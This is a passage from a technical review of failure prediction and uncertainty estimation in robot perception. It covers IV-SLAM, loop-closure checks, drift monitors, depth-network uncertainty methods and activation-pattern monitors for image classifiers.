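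SLAM systems already try to discard bad matches, usually by finding those that disagree with the rest. Rabiee and Biswas point out that this works best when most matches are good, but most catastrophic failures happen when most are bad. A test for blur or lack of texture would not help either, because the corners of a shadow can be sharp.

### How IV-SLAM learns which regions to distrust

The training labels are the SLAM system's own reprojection errors, collected without human help. These errors are unreliable as labels if the estimated camera pose is wrong. In the shadow example, the building's features would get large errors and the shadow's features small ones. During data collection, the robot therefore carries a lidar, and a lidar-based SLAM program provides a second estimate of each pose. A chi-squared test at the 5% level checks whether the two poses differ by more than the lidar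 system's expected error can explain. If they do, IV-SLAM leaves the frame out of the training data. IV-SLAM uses the lidar poses only for this check, so they don't need to be very accurate.

For each matched feature in the remaining frames, the program calculates the squared reprojection error, scaled by the precision expected at the image resolution where it found the feature. Gaussian process regression interpolates between these scattered values to produce a cost map of the whole image and estimates the map's uncertainty at each pixel. A network built on MobileNetV2, a compact image-recognition network, then learns to predict the cost map from a single camera image. Training ignores pixels where the map is too uncertain, such as those far from any feature.

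On a new drive, the network gives every pixel a cost from 0 (reliable) to 1 (unreliable). IV-SLAM divides the image into cells and limits the number of features it takes from each one in inverse proportion to the cell's total cost. If a cell's total cost is four times its neighbour's, its limit is a quarter as high.

### A separate loss for each feature

The features that remain enter bundle adjustment with a Huber loss, a penalty that grows more slowly once an error passes a threshold δ. ORB-SLAM, the system that IV-SLAM modifies, already has several stages for rejecting bad matches. IV-SLAM adds a threshold that depends on the predicted cost:

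δ = 7.82 (1 − c) / (1 + c).

The constant 7.82 is the squared error that a good stereo match should exceed only 5% of the time. A predicted cost of 0.2 gives δ = 5.21, and a cost of 0.8 gives δ = 0.87. If x is the squared error, the penalty is x up to δ and

2√(δx) − δ

beyond it. The formula printed in both the 2020 and 2023 papers differs from this one because it treats δ as a squared error in one line and as a plain error in the next. Taken literally, it would make the penalty for a feature with c = 0.2 drop from 5.2 to −3.4 as the squared error passed the threshold. The table uses the continuous version.

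| Squared error x | Penalty, c = 0 | Penalty, c = 0.2 | Penalty, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 20.1 | 17.6 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 48.1 | 40.5 | 17.8 |

In the shadow example, suppose each feature has a squared error of 25 under the explanation that doesn't fit it and 0 under the one that does. With c = 0 for all features, the total penalty is 40 × 20.1 ≈ 806 if the robot stood still and 60 × 20.1 ≈ 1,208 if it moved, so the optimiser wrongly selects standing still. If the network predicts c = 0.2 for the building features and c = 0.8 for the shadow features, the totals become 705 and 507, and the optimiser correctly selects movement.

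With these costs, the correction would no longer prevent the wrong answer if more than about 68% of the features were on the shadow, which is one reason to take fewer features from bad regions. The first row of the table shows that a predicted cost makes no difference to a feature whose error is already small. PROBE's enlarged covariances, by contrast, reduce a doubtful feature's influence at every error size.

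### IV-SLAM against ORB-SLAM

Rabiee and Biswas first checked the predictions in a driving simulator, where the true position of every point is known. They ranked the features by predicted cost and plotted the features' reprojection errors as an error-coverage curve. The ranking was much better than a random one, though they give no summary figure.

They then compared IV-SLAM with the stereo version of ORB-SLAM on KITTI, EuRoC and two datasets they collected themselves to include more reflections, glare, shadows and moving objects. One has more than 7 km of drives by a small wheeled robot on a university campus, and the other has more than 60 km by a simulated car. For KITTI and EuRoC, they tested each recording with a predictor trained on all the others in the same dataset. After a tracking failure, the system restarted from that point.

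| Test data | Translation error, ORB-SLAM | Translation error, IV-SLAM | Distance between tracking failures, ORB-SLAM | Distance between tracking failures, IV-SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.77% | 0.77% | No failures | No failures |
| EuRoC | 5.64% | 4.74% | One failure | One failure |
| Campus robot | 9.20% | 5.85% | 357 m | 621 m |
| Simulated car | 18.20% | 12.25% | 313 m | 450 m |

IV-SLAM's predictor made almost no difference on KITTI, where ORB-SLAM already works well. On EuRoC, about 70% of the average gain came from one difficult recording, where the error fell from 14.86% to 7.85%. IV-SLAM was slightly worse than ORB-SLAM on four of the other ten recordings.

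The gains were larger on the researchers' own data, but the campus result is based on few failures. At the measured rates, 7 km of driving would produce only about 20 failures for ORB-SLAM and 11 for IV-SLAM, and the test drives covered only part of that distance. The 44% improvement in simulation is probably more reliable because those drives were much longer. In both sets, the training drives included every type of condition in the test drives. Rabiee and Biswas tested the feature limits and the adjusted loss only together, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

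The translation errors cover only the stretches where tracking held. ORB-SLAM lost track more often, so IV-SLAM's true advantage is probably larger than the table shows. Scoring only the tracked frames can distort results badly. In *RGB-D SLAM on the Edge* (2026), the setting with the lowest error on one recording tracked only 141 of 1,054 frames.

In two of the simulated drives, however, IV-SLAM had more tracking failures than ORB-SLAM. Both drives included fast turns, during which little of the scene stays in view from one frame to the next. Rabiee and Biswas explain that IV-SLAM rejected features on the rough asphalt near the car and could not find enough others to replace them. ORB-SLAM kept the poor features and continued tracking, but with large errors. Requiring a minimum number of features per frame might prevent such failures, but IV-SLAM would then have to accept some bad matches.

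IV-SLAM also predicts costs from one image at a time. A pedestrian about to step forward can look the same as one standing still, so the network can learn only that pedestrians are risky in general. Rabiee and Biswas suggest using several frames in future work.

### Confidence weights in learned SLAM

ORB-SLAM matches features with hand-designed descriptors, while newer systems use neural networks. Better matching might remove the errors that IV-SLAM corrects, and predicting them would then no longer help.

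DROID-SLAM and related systems already include a form of failure prediction. For a pair of frames, a network estimates how far each pixel has moved and assigns a confidence to each estimate. Bundle adjustment uses the confidences as weights, and its result goes back into the network for another round. Because bundle adjustment is differentiable, training can adjust the confidences through their effect on the final result, without a separate set of recorded errors. Unlike IV-SLAM's cost map, the confidences are computed for a particular pair of frames, so they can reflect a fast turn that leaves little overlap between the two.

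*Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?* (Cioffi and Scaramuzza, 2026) tests how much these weights matter by putting DROID-SLAM's matching network into ORB-SLAM3, a later version of ORB-SLAM. One variant weighted all matches equally, while the other weighted them by the network's confidence and created no new map points from matches with confidence below 0.3. Both variants kept ORB-SLAM3's standard defences against outliers.

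The tests used TartanAir, a simulated dataset that also supplied the network's training data, and UZH-FPV, a set of real recordings from a racing drone. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Version of ORB-SLAM3 | TartanAir: recordings completed | TartanAir: average position error | UZH-FPV: recordings completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matching | 8 of 15 | – | 4 of 10 |
| Learned matching | 15 of 15 | 0.48 m | 5 of 10 |
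| Learned matching with confidence weights | 15 of 15 | 0.34 m | 10 of 10 |

On two of the drone recordings, missing frames made every version lose track, so "completed" there means only up to the gap.

On TartanAir, the weights reduced the error on 12 of the 15 recordings. They reduced it by 33% in an underwater scene with moving fish and plants, and by about 55% in a scene with dense, repetitive vegetation. On the drone recordings, the weights helped almost entirely by avoiding tracking failures. On the five drone recordings that both learned versions completed, the weights lowered the position error on two and raised it on three, and the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.69 m.

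Predicting feature reliability therefore still helps with a much stronger matching method, at least when motion is fast and images are poor. The weighted version also had a lower average error on the drone recordings than two complete learned systems, at 0.63 m compared with 1.38 m for DPVO and 2.87 m for DROID-SLAM. On TartanAir, however, DPVO and DROID-SLAM were more accurate, with errors of 0.24 m and 0.28 m.

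This is evidence for a form of output confidence, not for IV-SLAM's separate predictor, which Rabiee and Biswas tried only with ORB-SLAM. The two could complement each other. A network may match the corner of a moving shadow precisely and correctly assign the match high confidence, while an image-based predictor could learn that shadows are unreliable for estimating motion.

### Rejecting false loop closures

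A SLAM system with reliable features can still mistake one place for another. When a robot returns to a place it has mapped, the system can link the two visits and correct the error built up between them, a step called loop closure. If the two places only look alike, the link pulls distant parts of the map together. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that designers therefore often prefer missing some true closures to accepting false ones.

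The experiment by Cioffi and Scaramuzza included DPV-SLAM, which adds loop closure to DPVO. On TartanAir, its average error was 1.76 m, seven times that of DPVO, mainly because of false loop closures. On the drone recordings, adding loop closure reduced the error from 1.38 to 1.08 m.

A system can reduce this risk by checking each proposed closure before accepting it. *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (2026) does this with a match score computed from the attention values inside its reconstruction network. In an office with many similar-looking areas, false closures ruined the map when the system ran without the check. Adding the check let the system consider a wider range of candidates, and it found more closures without accepting any false ones.

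*V3DSAM* (2026) combines a test of the types of objects in view with a test of their geometry. On long indoor recordings with 11 true and 4 false loop-closure candidates, each test alone accepted two false closures, while the combination rejected all four and kept every true one. Four false candidates are too few to establish a reliable error rate. The camera paths were only about as accurate as those obtained with VGGT-SLAM 2.0's attention score, so a reconstruction network's own signals may be enough to screen loop closures.

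The number of loop closures a system accepts is a poor measure of how well it checks them. In a parking garage, ORB-SLAM3 accepted 43 more than *HuMemSLAM* (2026), which recognises places partly by their objects. But 10 of ORB-SLAM3's closures were false, compared with 1 of HuMemSLAM's, and ORB-SLAM3's position error was higher (3.6 m versus 3.0 m).

Some places, such as identical warehouse aisles, are so alike that neither appearance nor local geometry can distinguish them. *ROVER* (2025) also checks each proposed loop closure against the robot's estimated past path and rejects those that do not fit. This helps most while the path is still fairly accurate. After a long drive, when drift is large and the robot most needs a loop closure to correct it, a true closure may also look inconsistent with the path.

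### Predicting drift and tracking loss

A whole-system predictor estimates how far the robot's position is likely to be off, whatever the cause. In *Prediction of SLAM ATE Using an Ensemble Learning Regression Model*, Ali, Wan and Zhang (2023) trained a random forest to predict ORB-SLAM3's trajectory error from statistics of the raw sensor data. They report an average accuracy of up to 94.7% across three datasets and four operating modes, and predictions remained useful with only 20% of the training examples. Because the statistics summarise a whole recording, the method suits engineers who want to estimate performance without running every test, but it doesn't provide the running estimate a robot needs during a drive.

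*Human-in-the-Loop Neuro-Symbolic Drift Anticipation for Reliable Visual SLAM* (Nam and Jo, 2026) reports that SEESys (2024), the successor to DeepSEE (2023), uses a network that combines several types of data to estimate the current pose error, with an average delay of 37 milliseconds.

Nam and Jo added human advice to drift prediction to get earlier warnings. Their network estimates the risk of drift from signals such as image sharpness and processing delay. A person can describe the conditions aloud, and a language model turns the description into rules, such as giving more weight to sharpness when the image is dark. On one difficult EuRoC recording, the system warned of major drift 6.2 seconds ahead on average, compared with 2.4 seconds for DeepSEE. It gave at least five seconds' warning in 85.4% of cases, against 78.5%.

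These figures are weak evidence. The new system had an expert's description of the scene, which DeepSEE lacked, and it performed worse when the description was poor. Nam and Jo give no false-alarm rate, and a system that warned constantly would score 100% on early warnings. The DeepSEE figures are also consistent only if they cover different sets of events, because at least five seconds' warning in 78.5% of cases would imply an average of at least 3.9 seconds.

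A monitor can also look for signs of failure in the motion estimates alone. Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026), in *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, studied a drone that combined an IMU with a camera, a laser scanner or radar. When the IMU and the other sensor disagree, the estimated velocity tends to jitter. Their method measures how much of the last second's velocity signal lies at high frequencies and raises an alarm when that amount exceeds a threshold.

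The reported covariance often does not reflect such disagreements. An optimiser can fit a bad camera measurement by changing its estimate of the IMU's bias, a slowly varying offset in its readings. The measurements then appear consistent, and the covariance stays small even though the estimated position is wrong.

Across three estimators, the jitter test found 51–58% of the labelled failures, and 60–84% of its alarms were correct. Only about 8% of the labelled data was faulty, so these alarms were far better than chance. Most of the healthy flight was slow, averaging 0.14 m/s. Faster motion also adds high-frequency power, which could cause false alarms on a more agile drone.

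### Systems that fail without losing track

Rabiee and Biswas counted how often IV-SLAM lost its position. That count is less informative for learned systems, which often keep producing poses whatever the images contain. In *Failure or Drift?* (2026), Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper added synthetic noise, blur, rain, fog and other disturbances to one KITTI recording. ORB-SLAM2 returned a usable path in 62 of 101 attempts. DPVO and DROID-SLAM returned one every time, but their position errors often exceeded 100 m under the more realistic disturbances.

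DPVO and DROID-SLAM would have a perfect score in this test if they were judged by distance between tracking failures. A robot that loses tracking can stop or use another sensor, but it gets no comparable warning when its estimated path is smooth but in the wrong place. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (2026) blames this kind of problem on a research culture that rewards low error on standard benchmarks and neglects whether a system can judge its own reliability.

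The clearest case is *Confidently Lost* (Rajule, Neelamagam and Bera, 2026), which tested MASt3R-SLAM in near-darkness. For each pair of images, this system's network predicts every pixel's 3D position twice, once from each view, and accepts a match if the predictions agree to within 10 cm. In the dark, both predictions were wrong in the same way. On five dark recordings, 97–100% of the accepted matches were more than 5 pixels from where the true geometry allowed them to be, which is no better than pairing pixels at random. Two frames of pure noise produced the same level of agreement as two real dark frames, about 94%.

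The high agreement also disrupted the rest of the system. MASt3R-SLAM adds a keyframe to its map only when too few confident matches link the new frame to the previous keyframe. On one dark recording of 1,605 frames, agreement was so high that the system kept only seven, while running at normal speed and reporting no errors. On another, it accepted 497 of 543 possible matches to places it had already seen, many of them wrong.

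Confidence weighting cannot fix this, because the confidence is wrong. Rajule and colleagues instead use unusually high agreement between keyframes as the alarm. Over 66 runs, 11 of which had failed, this gave an AUROC of 0.95. With a threshold of 0.65, it caught nine of the 11 failures with no false alarms. But they chose the threshold on these same runs, and it did not transfer to the camera of a four-legged robot, where a healthy walk scored 0.72, above the threshold. The alarm can also be slow, since it needs at least two keyframes. On three silent failures, the first reading came after 5.6 to 10.5 seconds.

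A normal agreement reading does not guarantee a good map either. When the researchers tightened the agreement limit from 10 cm to 2 cm, the seven-keyframe run rose to 71 keyframes and its agreement fell into the normal range. Its position error was still 1.24 m in a room of about 3 × 4 m.

Rajule and colleagues also used the alarm to trigger a switch to network weights adapted for low light. On the recording that had produced seven keyframes, the switch raised the count to 187, with a position error of 1.27 m. When the four-legged robot walked in the dark, the alarm went off at frame 179 and the system switched weights, but it still lost track of its position. The adapted network had also lost track when it ran from the start.

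## Depth estimation: separate error predictors and built-in uncertainty

In near-darkness, MASt3R-SLAM made confident mistakes when locating pixels in space. Depth estimation is a simpler version of that task. In 2023, Rabiee and Biswas used it to compare a separate failure predictor with networks that estimate their own uncertainty.

### Measuring with two cameras, guessing with one

In stereo vision, the disparity is the shift of a point between the two images, in pixels. The depth is then

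Z = f B / d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the disparity. With f = 700 and B = 0.12 m, a point 2 m away has a disparity of 42 pixels and a point 10 m away has one of 8.4. If the system measures one pixel too little, it puts the first point at 2.05 m and the second at 11.35 m. With a failure threshold of 1 m, the same matching error is harmless close to the robot and a failure further away.

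Much larger errors occur when the system matches the wrong points. On a blank wall or a repeated pattern, many points match equally well, and a patch of background beside a nearby object may be visible to only one camera. Stereo networks fill in these areas with depths that their training makes likely, so parts of a smooth, plausible depth map may not be based on any real match.

A single image does not determine distance, since a blank wall could look the same in a photograph taken from 1 m or 5 m away. A one-camera (monocular) network therefore has to rely on learned clues, such as the usual size of a door. Early monocular networks generalised poorly beyond their training data, according to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026). The newest ones, called foundation models, learn from tens of millions of images.

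Foundation models still make large errors in everyday scenes. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent models on 4,406 images from seven datasets. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. The best model failed on 7.7% of images, averaged over the datasets. Across all the models, 78.8% of failures had the right shape but the wrong scale, meaning that all the depths were wrong by about the same factor. A failure predictor for such a model therefore often has to assess the image as a whole, because no part of the depth map stands out.

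The causes of depth errors are less certain than published explanations suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) used eight monocular models to check the causes researchers usually name. Labels attributing errors to object boundaries agreed fairly well with annotations on one indoor dataset (AUROC 0.85) and less well on another (0.69). Labels attributing errors to a lack of texture were near chance, and the label for reflections did not transfer to synthetic images. This is another reason to learn from recorded errors instead of listing risky surfaces by hand.

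### Confidence from the depth estimator itself

*On the confidence of stereo matching in a deep-learning era* (Poggi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reviews and tests confidence scores from more than ten years of stereo research. One simple hand-made score matches a point from the left image to the right and back, and lowers the confidence if the return match misses the starting point. Another compares the candidate matches and gives high confidence only if one is clearly better than the rest. Learned measures use a model trained to recognise wrong matches, often from the disparity map or the matching scores. They resemble a failure predictor, but many depend on the stereo system's intermediate results rather than the camera image alone.

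Robots still use simple checks on depth estimates. In *Uncertainty Aware Mapping for Vision-Based Underwater Robots* (2025), a robot compares the learned features of the two matched points and discards the depth estimate if the features are not similar enough. This can remove poor matches in murky water, but probably not clear reflections in puddles.

With one camera, there is no stereo match to check. A common solution is to train the depth network to also output the variance of its error at each pixel, using the same Gaussian loss as CELLO. This adds almost no computation. But *HybridFlow* (2025) reports that the variance maps from such networks closely resembled the predicted depth. These maps may reflect little more than a rule that depth is harder to estimate for distant surfaces. They could rank pixels by error well in many scenes and still miss errors on a glossy floor nearby.

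An ensemble instead measures disagreement among separately trained copies of the network. Monte Carlo dropout, which IVOA applied to its failure predictor, gets its several answers from one network. If the N answers for a pixel are μ₁ to μ_N, with mean μ̄, the total variance is

σ²_total = σ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

In the version Rabiee and Biswas tested, σ is a fixed error that the engineer assigns to every depth estimate. If three networks estimate a pixel's depth at 9.8, 10.0 and 10.5 m, their disagreement alone gives a standard deviation of 0.29 m, which implies a 0.07% risk of an error above 1 m. With σ = 0.5 m, the total standard deviation is 0.58 m and the risk is about 8%, so the choice of σ can affect the estimated risk more than the disagreement does.

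*On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* (2020) was the first broad comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in depth networks that learn from video or stereo images without depth labels. Earlier work on these networks focused on accuracy and rarely measured the quality of their uncertainty estimates. The comparison also showed that modelling uncertainty could make the depth estimates more accurate. *MonoProb* (2023) trained a network to return a depth and its expected error in a single pass, without increasing running time.

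### A separate predictor against an ensemble

Rabiee and Biswas ran their comparison on GA-Net, a neural network for stereo depth, in the AirSim driving simulator, which supplies a reference depth for every pixel. They trained GA-Net and the failure predictor on drives through a simulated city. They tested both on new drives through the same city in the same kinds of weather, and in a residential neighbourhood absent from the training data. They counted a depth error above 1 m as a failure.

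The ensemble consisted of three GA-Nets, and the dropout method ran one GA-Net three times. The researchers tuned σ for each method on the training data and also tested both methods without tuning.

| Method | F1, city | F1, neighbourhood | Recall, city | Recall, neighbourhood | Negative log likelihood, city | Negative log likelihood, neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictor | 0.687 | 0.652 | 0.870 | 0.816 | −0.872 | −0.806 |
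| Ensemble | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.853 | 0.827 | −0.818 | −0.770 |
| Dropout | 0.626 | 0.672 | 0.800 | 0.812 | −0.785 | −0.750 |
| Ensemble, untuned | 0.616 | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.500 | −0.619 | −0.529 |
| Dropout, untuned | 0.494 | 0.488 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.619 | −0.529 |

In both places, the ensemble classified failures with a higher F1 score, but the separate predictor had a lower (better) negative log likelihood. This suggests that the predictor's probabilities were closer to the actual frequency of errors. That would make sense, because it was trained to predict the error distribution, while an ensemble's disagreement is only an indirect sign of error.

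The recall column evidently averages the recall for good pixels with the recall for failed pixels, so a monitor that never gave a warning would score 0.5, as untuned dropout did. The other scores for untuned dropout fit this reading if failures made up about 2.5% of pixels in the city and 4.7% in the neighbourhood. With those shares, one can use the published averages to calculate the figures a robot designer would want.

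| Method | Failures caught, city | Failures caught, neighbourhood | Warnings that were correct, city | Warnings that were correct, neighbourhood | Good pixels flagged, city | Good pixels flagged, neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictor | 80% | 74% | 27% | 25% | 5% | 11% |
| Ensemble | 74% | 72% | 34% | 36% | 4% | 6% |
| Dropout | 67% | 72% | 19% | 28% | 7% | 9% |

In the city, the separate predictor caught more failures than the ensemble but gave more false warnings. In the neighbourhood, the separate predictor's false-alarm rate doubled. The share of its warnings that were correct hardly fell, but only because failures were almost twice as common there. The ensemble's F1 also stayed steady partly for this reason, since its false-alarm rate rose too.

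Rabiee and Biswas write that every method predicted failures less accurately in the neighbourhood. Their table supports this for negative log likelihood, but tuned dropout's F1 score rose and the ensemble's stayed the same. They don't state the probability at which a pixel counted as a predicted failure. A higher cut-off might have given the separate predictor fewer false alarms and a better F1, so an AUROC or a precision-recall curve would have made a fairer comparison.

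The paper also doesn't give the formula behind the negative values in its likelihood result. The three-slice error distribution cannot produce them, because with a 1 m threshold its density never exceeds 0.5 per metre, so its score would be at least 0.69. The separate predictor scores better, but the size of its lead has no clear meaning.

The differences in speed and memory are easier to interpret. The separate predictor took 17 ms per image and 17 MB of memory, against 245 ms and 222 MB for the ensemble or dropout. But the robot also has to run GA-Net to estimate depth. If the 245 ms covers three runs of GA-Net, one run takes about 82 ms, and depth plus failure prediction takes about 98 ms. With the separate predictor, the whole system would then be 2.5 times as fast, not 15 times, and would process about ten frames a second instead of four.

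Rabiee and Biswas also averaged three separately trained failure predictors to try to improve performance in the neighbourhood. The negative log likelihood barely changed, from −0.806 to −0.808, and the F1 score fell from 0.652 to 0.640.

### When both networks see the same image

If the depth network and the failure predictor are both neural networks that receive the same image, whatever causes errors in one may also cause errors in the other. Rabiee and Biswas raise this objection themselves, and answer that the predictor has a different and easier task. If an image is too dark, the depth network still has to estimate a distance for every pixel, while the predictor only has to detect that the image is too dark.

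This is a good answer for errors caused by missing information (aleatoric uncertainty), which they say the predictor is meant to estimate. It doesn't cover a sharp, well-lit image of something absent from the training data. Such an image may contain all the information needed to estimate depth, leaving no gap for the predictor to detect, and the predictor has had no examples of the error to learn from.

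The neighbourhood test is somewhat reassuring because the predictor still caught about three-quarters of the failures in a place new to both networks. But the simulator and cameras were the same as in the city, and the failures it caught included some on foliage, poles and the edges of cars, which are common in a city too. Rabiee and Biswas did not score new kinds of failure separately, so we can't tell from this test whether the predictor missed those more often.

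Separately developed depth networks share blind spots. Jiang and colleagues gave all 11 models the camera's focal length and compared their failures on the same images. On the two hardest datasets, the correlation between two models' failures averaged 0.23 and 0.24, against about zero when the researchers shuffled the failures among images of the same scene. Some of the models have related designs, which accounts for part of the overlap. In four recordings of flat printed patterns, the models consistently underestimated depth in 43 of the 44 combinations of model and recording. An ensemble of these models could agree closely on a distance that was much too short.

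Many of the shared failures were photographs of an empty table. In matched pairs of images, adding objects to the table reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 models, probably because the objects provide clues to size. The empty-table images lack information, so the reply by Rabiee and Biswas applies. A separate predictor, which Jiang and colleagues did not test, might learn that an empty table gives few clues to scale, even where the members of an ensemble agree.

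Ensembles can also fail badly in unfamiliar scenes. In *UfM*, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) tested an indoor-trained ensemble on outdoor scenes. Almost none of its depths were accurate, but the ensemble's uncertainty stayed far too low. If all the networks predict room-sized distances, they may differ from each other by only a metre when the true error is tens of metres.

### Pretrained depth models, 2025–2026

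Training several copies of a foundation model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have recently looked for less demanding ways to estimate uncertainty. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) added five uncertainty estimation methods to Depth Anything V2, a widely used monocular model, and fine-tuned it for each of four datasets. The table gives the results of the largest version on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes.

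| Source of uncertainty | Inaccurate pixels flagged | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Variance output | 91% | 57 ms |
| Dropout, ten passes | 80% | 570 ms |
| Ten output heads on a shared network | 73% | 132 ms |
| Original image and two flipped copies | 60% | 173 ms |
| Learned confidence | 27% | 57 ms |

The model without any uncertainty method also took 57 ms, so the best method added no measurable delay. A pixel counted as flagged if its uncertainty was above the median for that image. Random scores would therefore flag 50% of the inaccurate pixels, and learned confidence flagged far fewer.

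The variance output did worse on other data. It flagged 62–71% of inaccurate pixels on city streets and at most 62% on household objects, where the training images were synthetic and the test images were real. On aerial photographs, the smallest version flagged only 24%. Landgraf and colleagues suspect that the very large distances in these photographs disrupted training, and they had not adjusted the settings to compensate.

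Half of the pixels in each image are flagged, regardless of how accurate the depth map is. The test therefore cannot show whether a method detects when a whole image has the wrong scale, which Jiang and colleagues found to be the main problem.

Sudhakar and colleagues trained a smaller network on NYUv2 and tested it in less familiar scenes, using 100 sequences from ScanNet, another indoor dataset. Their own method compares the network's depth predictions for the same part of a room from different positions. It stores earlier predictions as fewer than 700 three-dimensional blobs for a whole room and raises the uncertainty where a new prediction does not fit them. All the methods below also use a variance output. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual share of pixels whose estimated depth is within 25% of the true depth.

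| Method | Negative log likelihood | Calibration error | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output alone | 4.10 | 0.24 | 10 mJ |
| Dropout, ten passes | 3.87 | 0.24 | 1,854 mJ |
| Ensemble of ten | 1.33 | 0.17 | 1,857 mJ |
| Variance output with view comparison | 1.11 | 0.13 | 61 mJ |
| Ensemble with view comparison | 0.96 | 0.12 | 66 mJ |

The last method needs little computation because it runs only one ensemble member on each frame, rotating through them. The variance output was the worst method here, though it was the best in most of the tests by Landgraf and colleagues. The two studies used different networks and scores, but the contrast is consistent with what Fei and colleagues found: their learned IMU covariances tended to be too small on new flights. The view comparison also works on Depth Anything V2 without retraining. On the same 100 sequences, it had a calibration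 error of 0.14, while the model's depth estimates were within 25% of the true depth for 76% of pixels.

The view comparison needs the camera's position for each frame and assumes that nothing in the scene moves. It also underestimates errors of scale. For example, a network that makes every distance 20% too long places a wall at 6 m when it is 5 m away. After the robot moves 1 m closer, the network places the wall at 4.8 m, while the earlier estimate implies 5 m. The two estimates differ by 0.2 m, but the current error is 0.8 m.

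Models that reconstruct a scene directly from several images, such as MASt3R, supply a confidence C for each pixel. For a pixel with error e, the training loss is

C e − α log C,

where α is a constant. A high confidence makes errors more costly, and the second term stops the network from avoiding this cost by always giving a low one. For a group of pixels with the same confidence, the loss is lowest when C equals α divided by their average error. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) concludes that α/C can serve as an estimate of the expected error. But the design of these networks keeps C above 1, so this estimate can never exceed α. If α is 0.2, a pixel with an expected error of 0.05 should get a confidence of 4, while pixels with expected errors of 0.3 and 3 would both end up close to the minimum of 1.

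The formula also describes only errors like those in training. *Trust It or Not* (2026) warns that the confidence can match the real errors poorly on reflective or blank surfaces and in unfamiliar data, and replaces it with a predicted probability distribution. The numbers can also be misread. *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026) examines a related model whose published description refers to uncertainty maps, but the released software produces confidence maps, in which high values mean low uncertainty. An engineer who relied on the description would most trust the pixels with the lowest confidence.

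Some newer stereo models can generate several different depth maps for the same pair of images, so disagreement can be measured with one model instead of an ensemble. *Do Deep Stereo Models Learn Shape Priors?* (2026) took ten samples for each of 100 test scenes. Keeping only the half of the pixels where the samples agreed most reduced the average disparity error from 0.146 to 0.008 pixels. Keeping the half with the smallest actual errors would have reduced it to 0.005. Uncertainty was five times as high at object boundaries as elsewhere, so much of this success may come from detecting edges.

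*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) trains a separate error predictor for a finished depth network, using about 3,000 of the network's own training images. Because the network has already learned from these images, the predictor may underestimate the network's errors. Altering the images before training the predictors on them greatly improved the predictors. The depth network kept its accuracy, and its average error was lower than that of an ensemble trained to output variances. However, the main tests used a predictor with the same architecture as the depth network, which loses much of the speed advantage that Rabiee and Biswas found with GA-Net. Neither Landgraf and colleagues nor Sudhakar and colleagues tried a separate predictor on Depth Anything V2. It is therefore unclear whether one would beat the variance output on familiar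 scenes, where that output adds almost no computation, or the comparison of views on new scenes.

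## Reading the perception network's activations, 2018–2026

Rabiee and Biswas's failure predictor for GA-Net takes only the camera image as input. It does not use GA-Net's activations, the many intermediate values the network computes to produce a depth map. Since 2018, several research groups have used activations to predict failures, mostly in networks that detect cars and pedestrians.

A vision network processes an image in layers. Each layer applies a set of filters, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. Many networks then set the negative numbers to zero, a step called ReLU. Early layers respond to edges and fine texture on a detailed grid, while deeper layers respond to larger patterns, such as wheels or heads, on a coarser grid. Many object detectors use ResNet-50 as their backbone, the part that extracts features.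 ResNet-50's four stages output 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 feature maps. The rest of the detector turns the feature maps into a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score.

That list can omit evidence of an error. A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no confidence score, even if some feature maps responded weakly to the pedestrian's legs. Converting scores to probabilities also loses information, because the usual formula, softmax, depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 12 and 10 give the first category a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 3 and 1, although the second pair reflects a much weaker response. But if a pedestrian triggers no response in any layer, a predictor can only recognise conditions, such as darkness, in which the detector often misses people.

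### Stored on/off patterns

An early method, from Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka's *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), records only which neurons are active in a layer near the output of a trained image classifier. For each category, it stores the on/off pattern of every training image that the classifier got right, counting a neuron as "on" if its value after ReLU is above zero. On a new image, the monitor raises an alarm if the pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted category in more than γ neurons. For example, if γ = 1 and the only stored pattern is 10110, the pattern 10010 passes but 00010 raises an alarm.

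| Task | γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0 | 7.7% | 11% |
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 2.0% | 22% |
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 0.6% | 32% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.9% | 10% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.0% | 19% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.1% | 41% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.6% | 55% |

A larger γ makes the monitor's alarms more reliable but causes it to miss more errors. The digit classifier was wrong on 1.19% of images, so the monitor caught about 69% of its mistakes with γ = 0 and only 16% with γ = 2. The stop-sign percentages are consistent with a test on only 240 images. If that was the test size, the last row represents 11 alarms, six of them correct.

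Cheng and colleagues point out that an alarm always means the pattern is outside the stored set, which should make the monitor easier to certify for safety. But the method is still novelty detection, so it raises false alarms and can miss failures on familiar but difficult inputs. It also ignores how strongly each neuron responds, and its storage format can handle only about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the researchers propose monitoring only the neurons that most affect the classifier's answer.

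### Learning when a classifier is wrong

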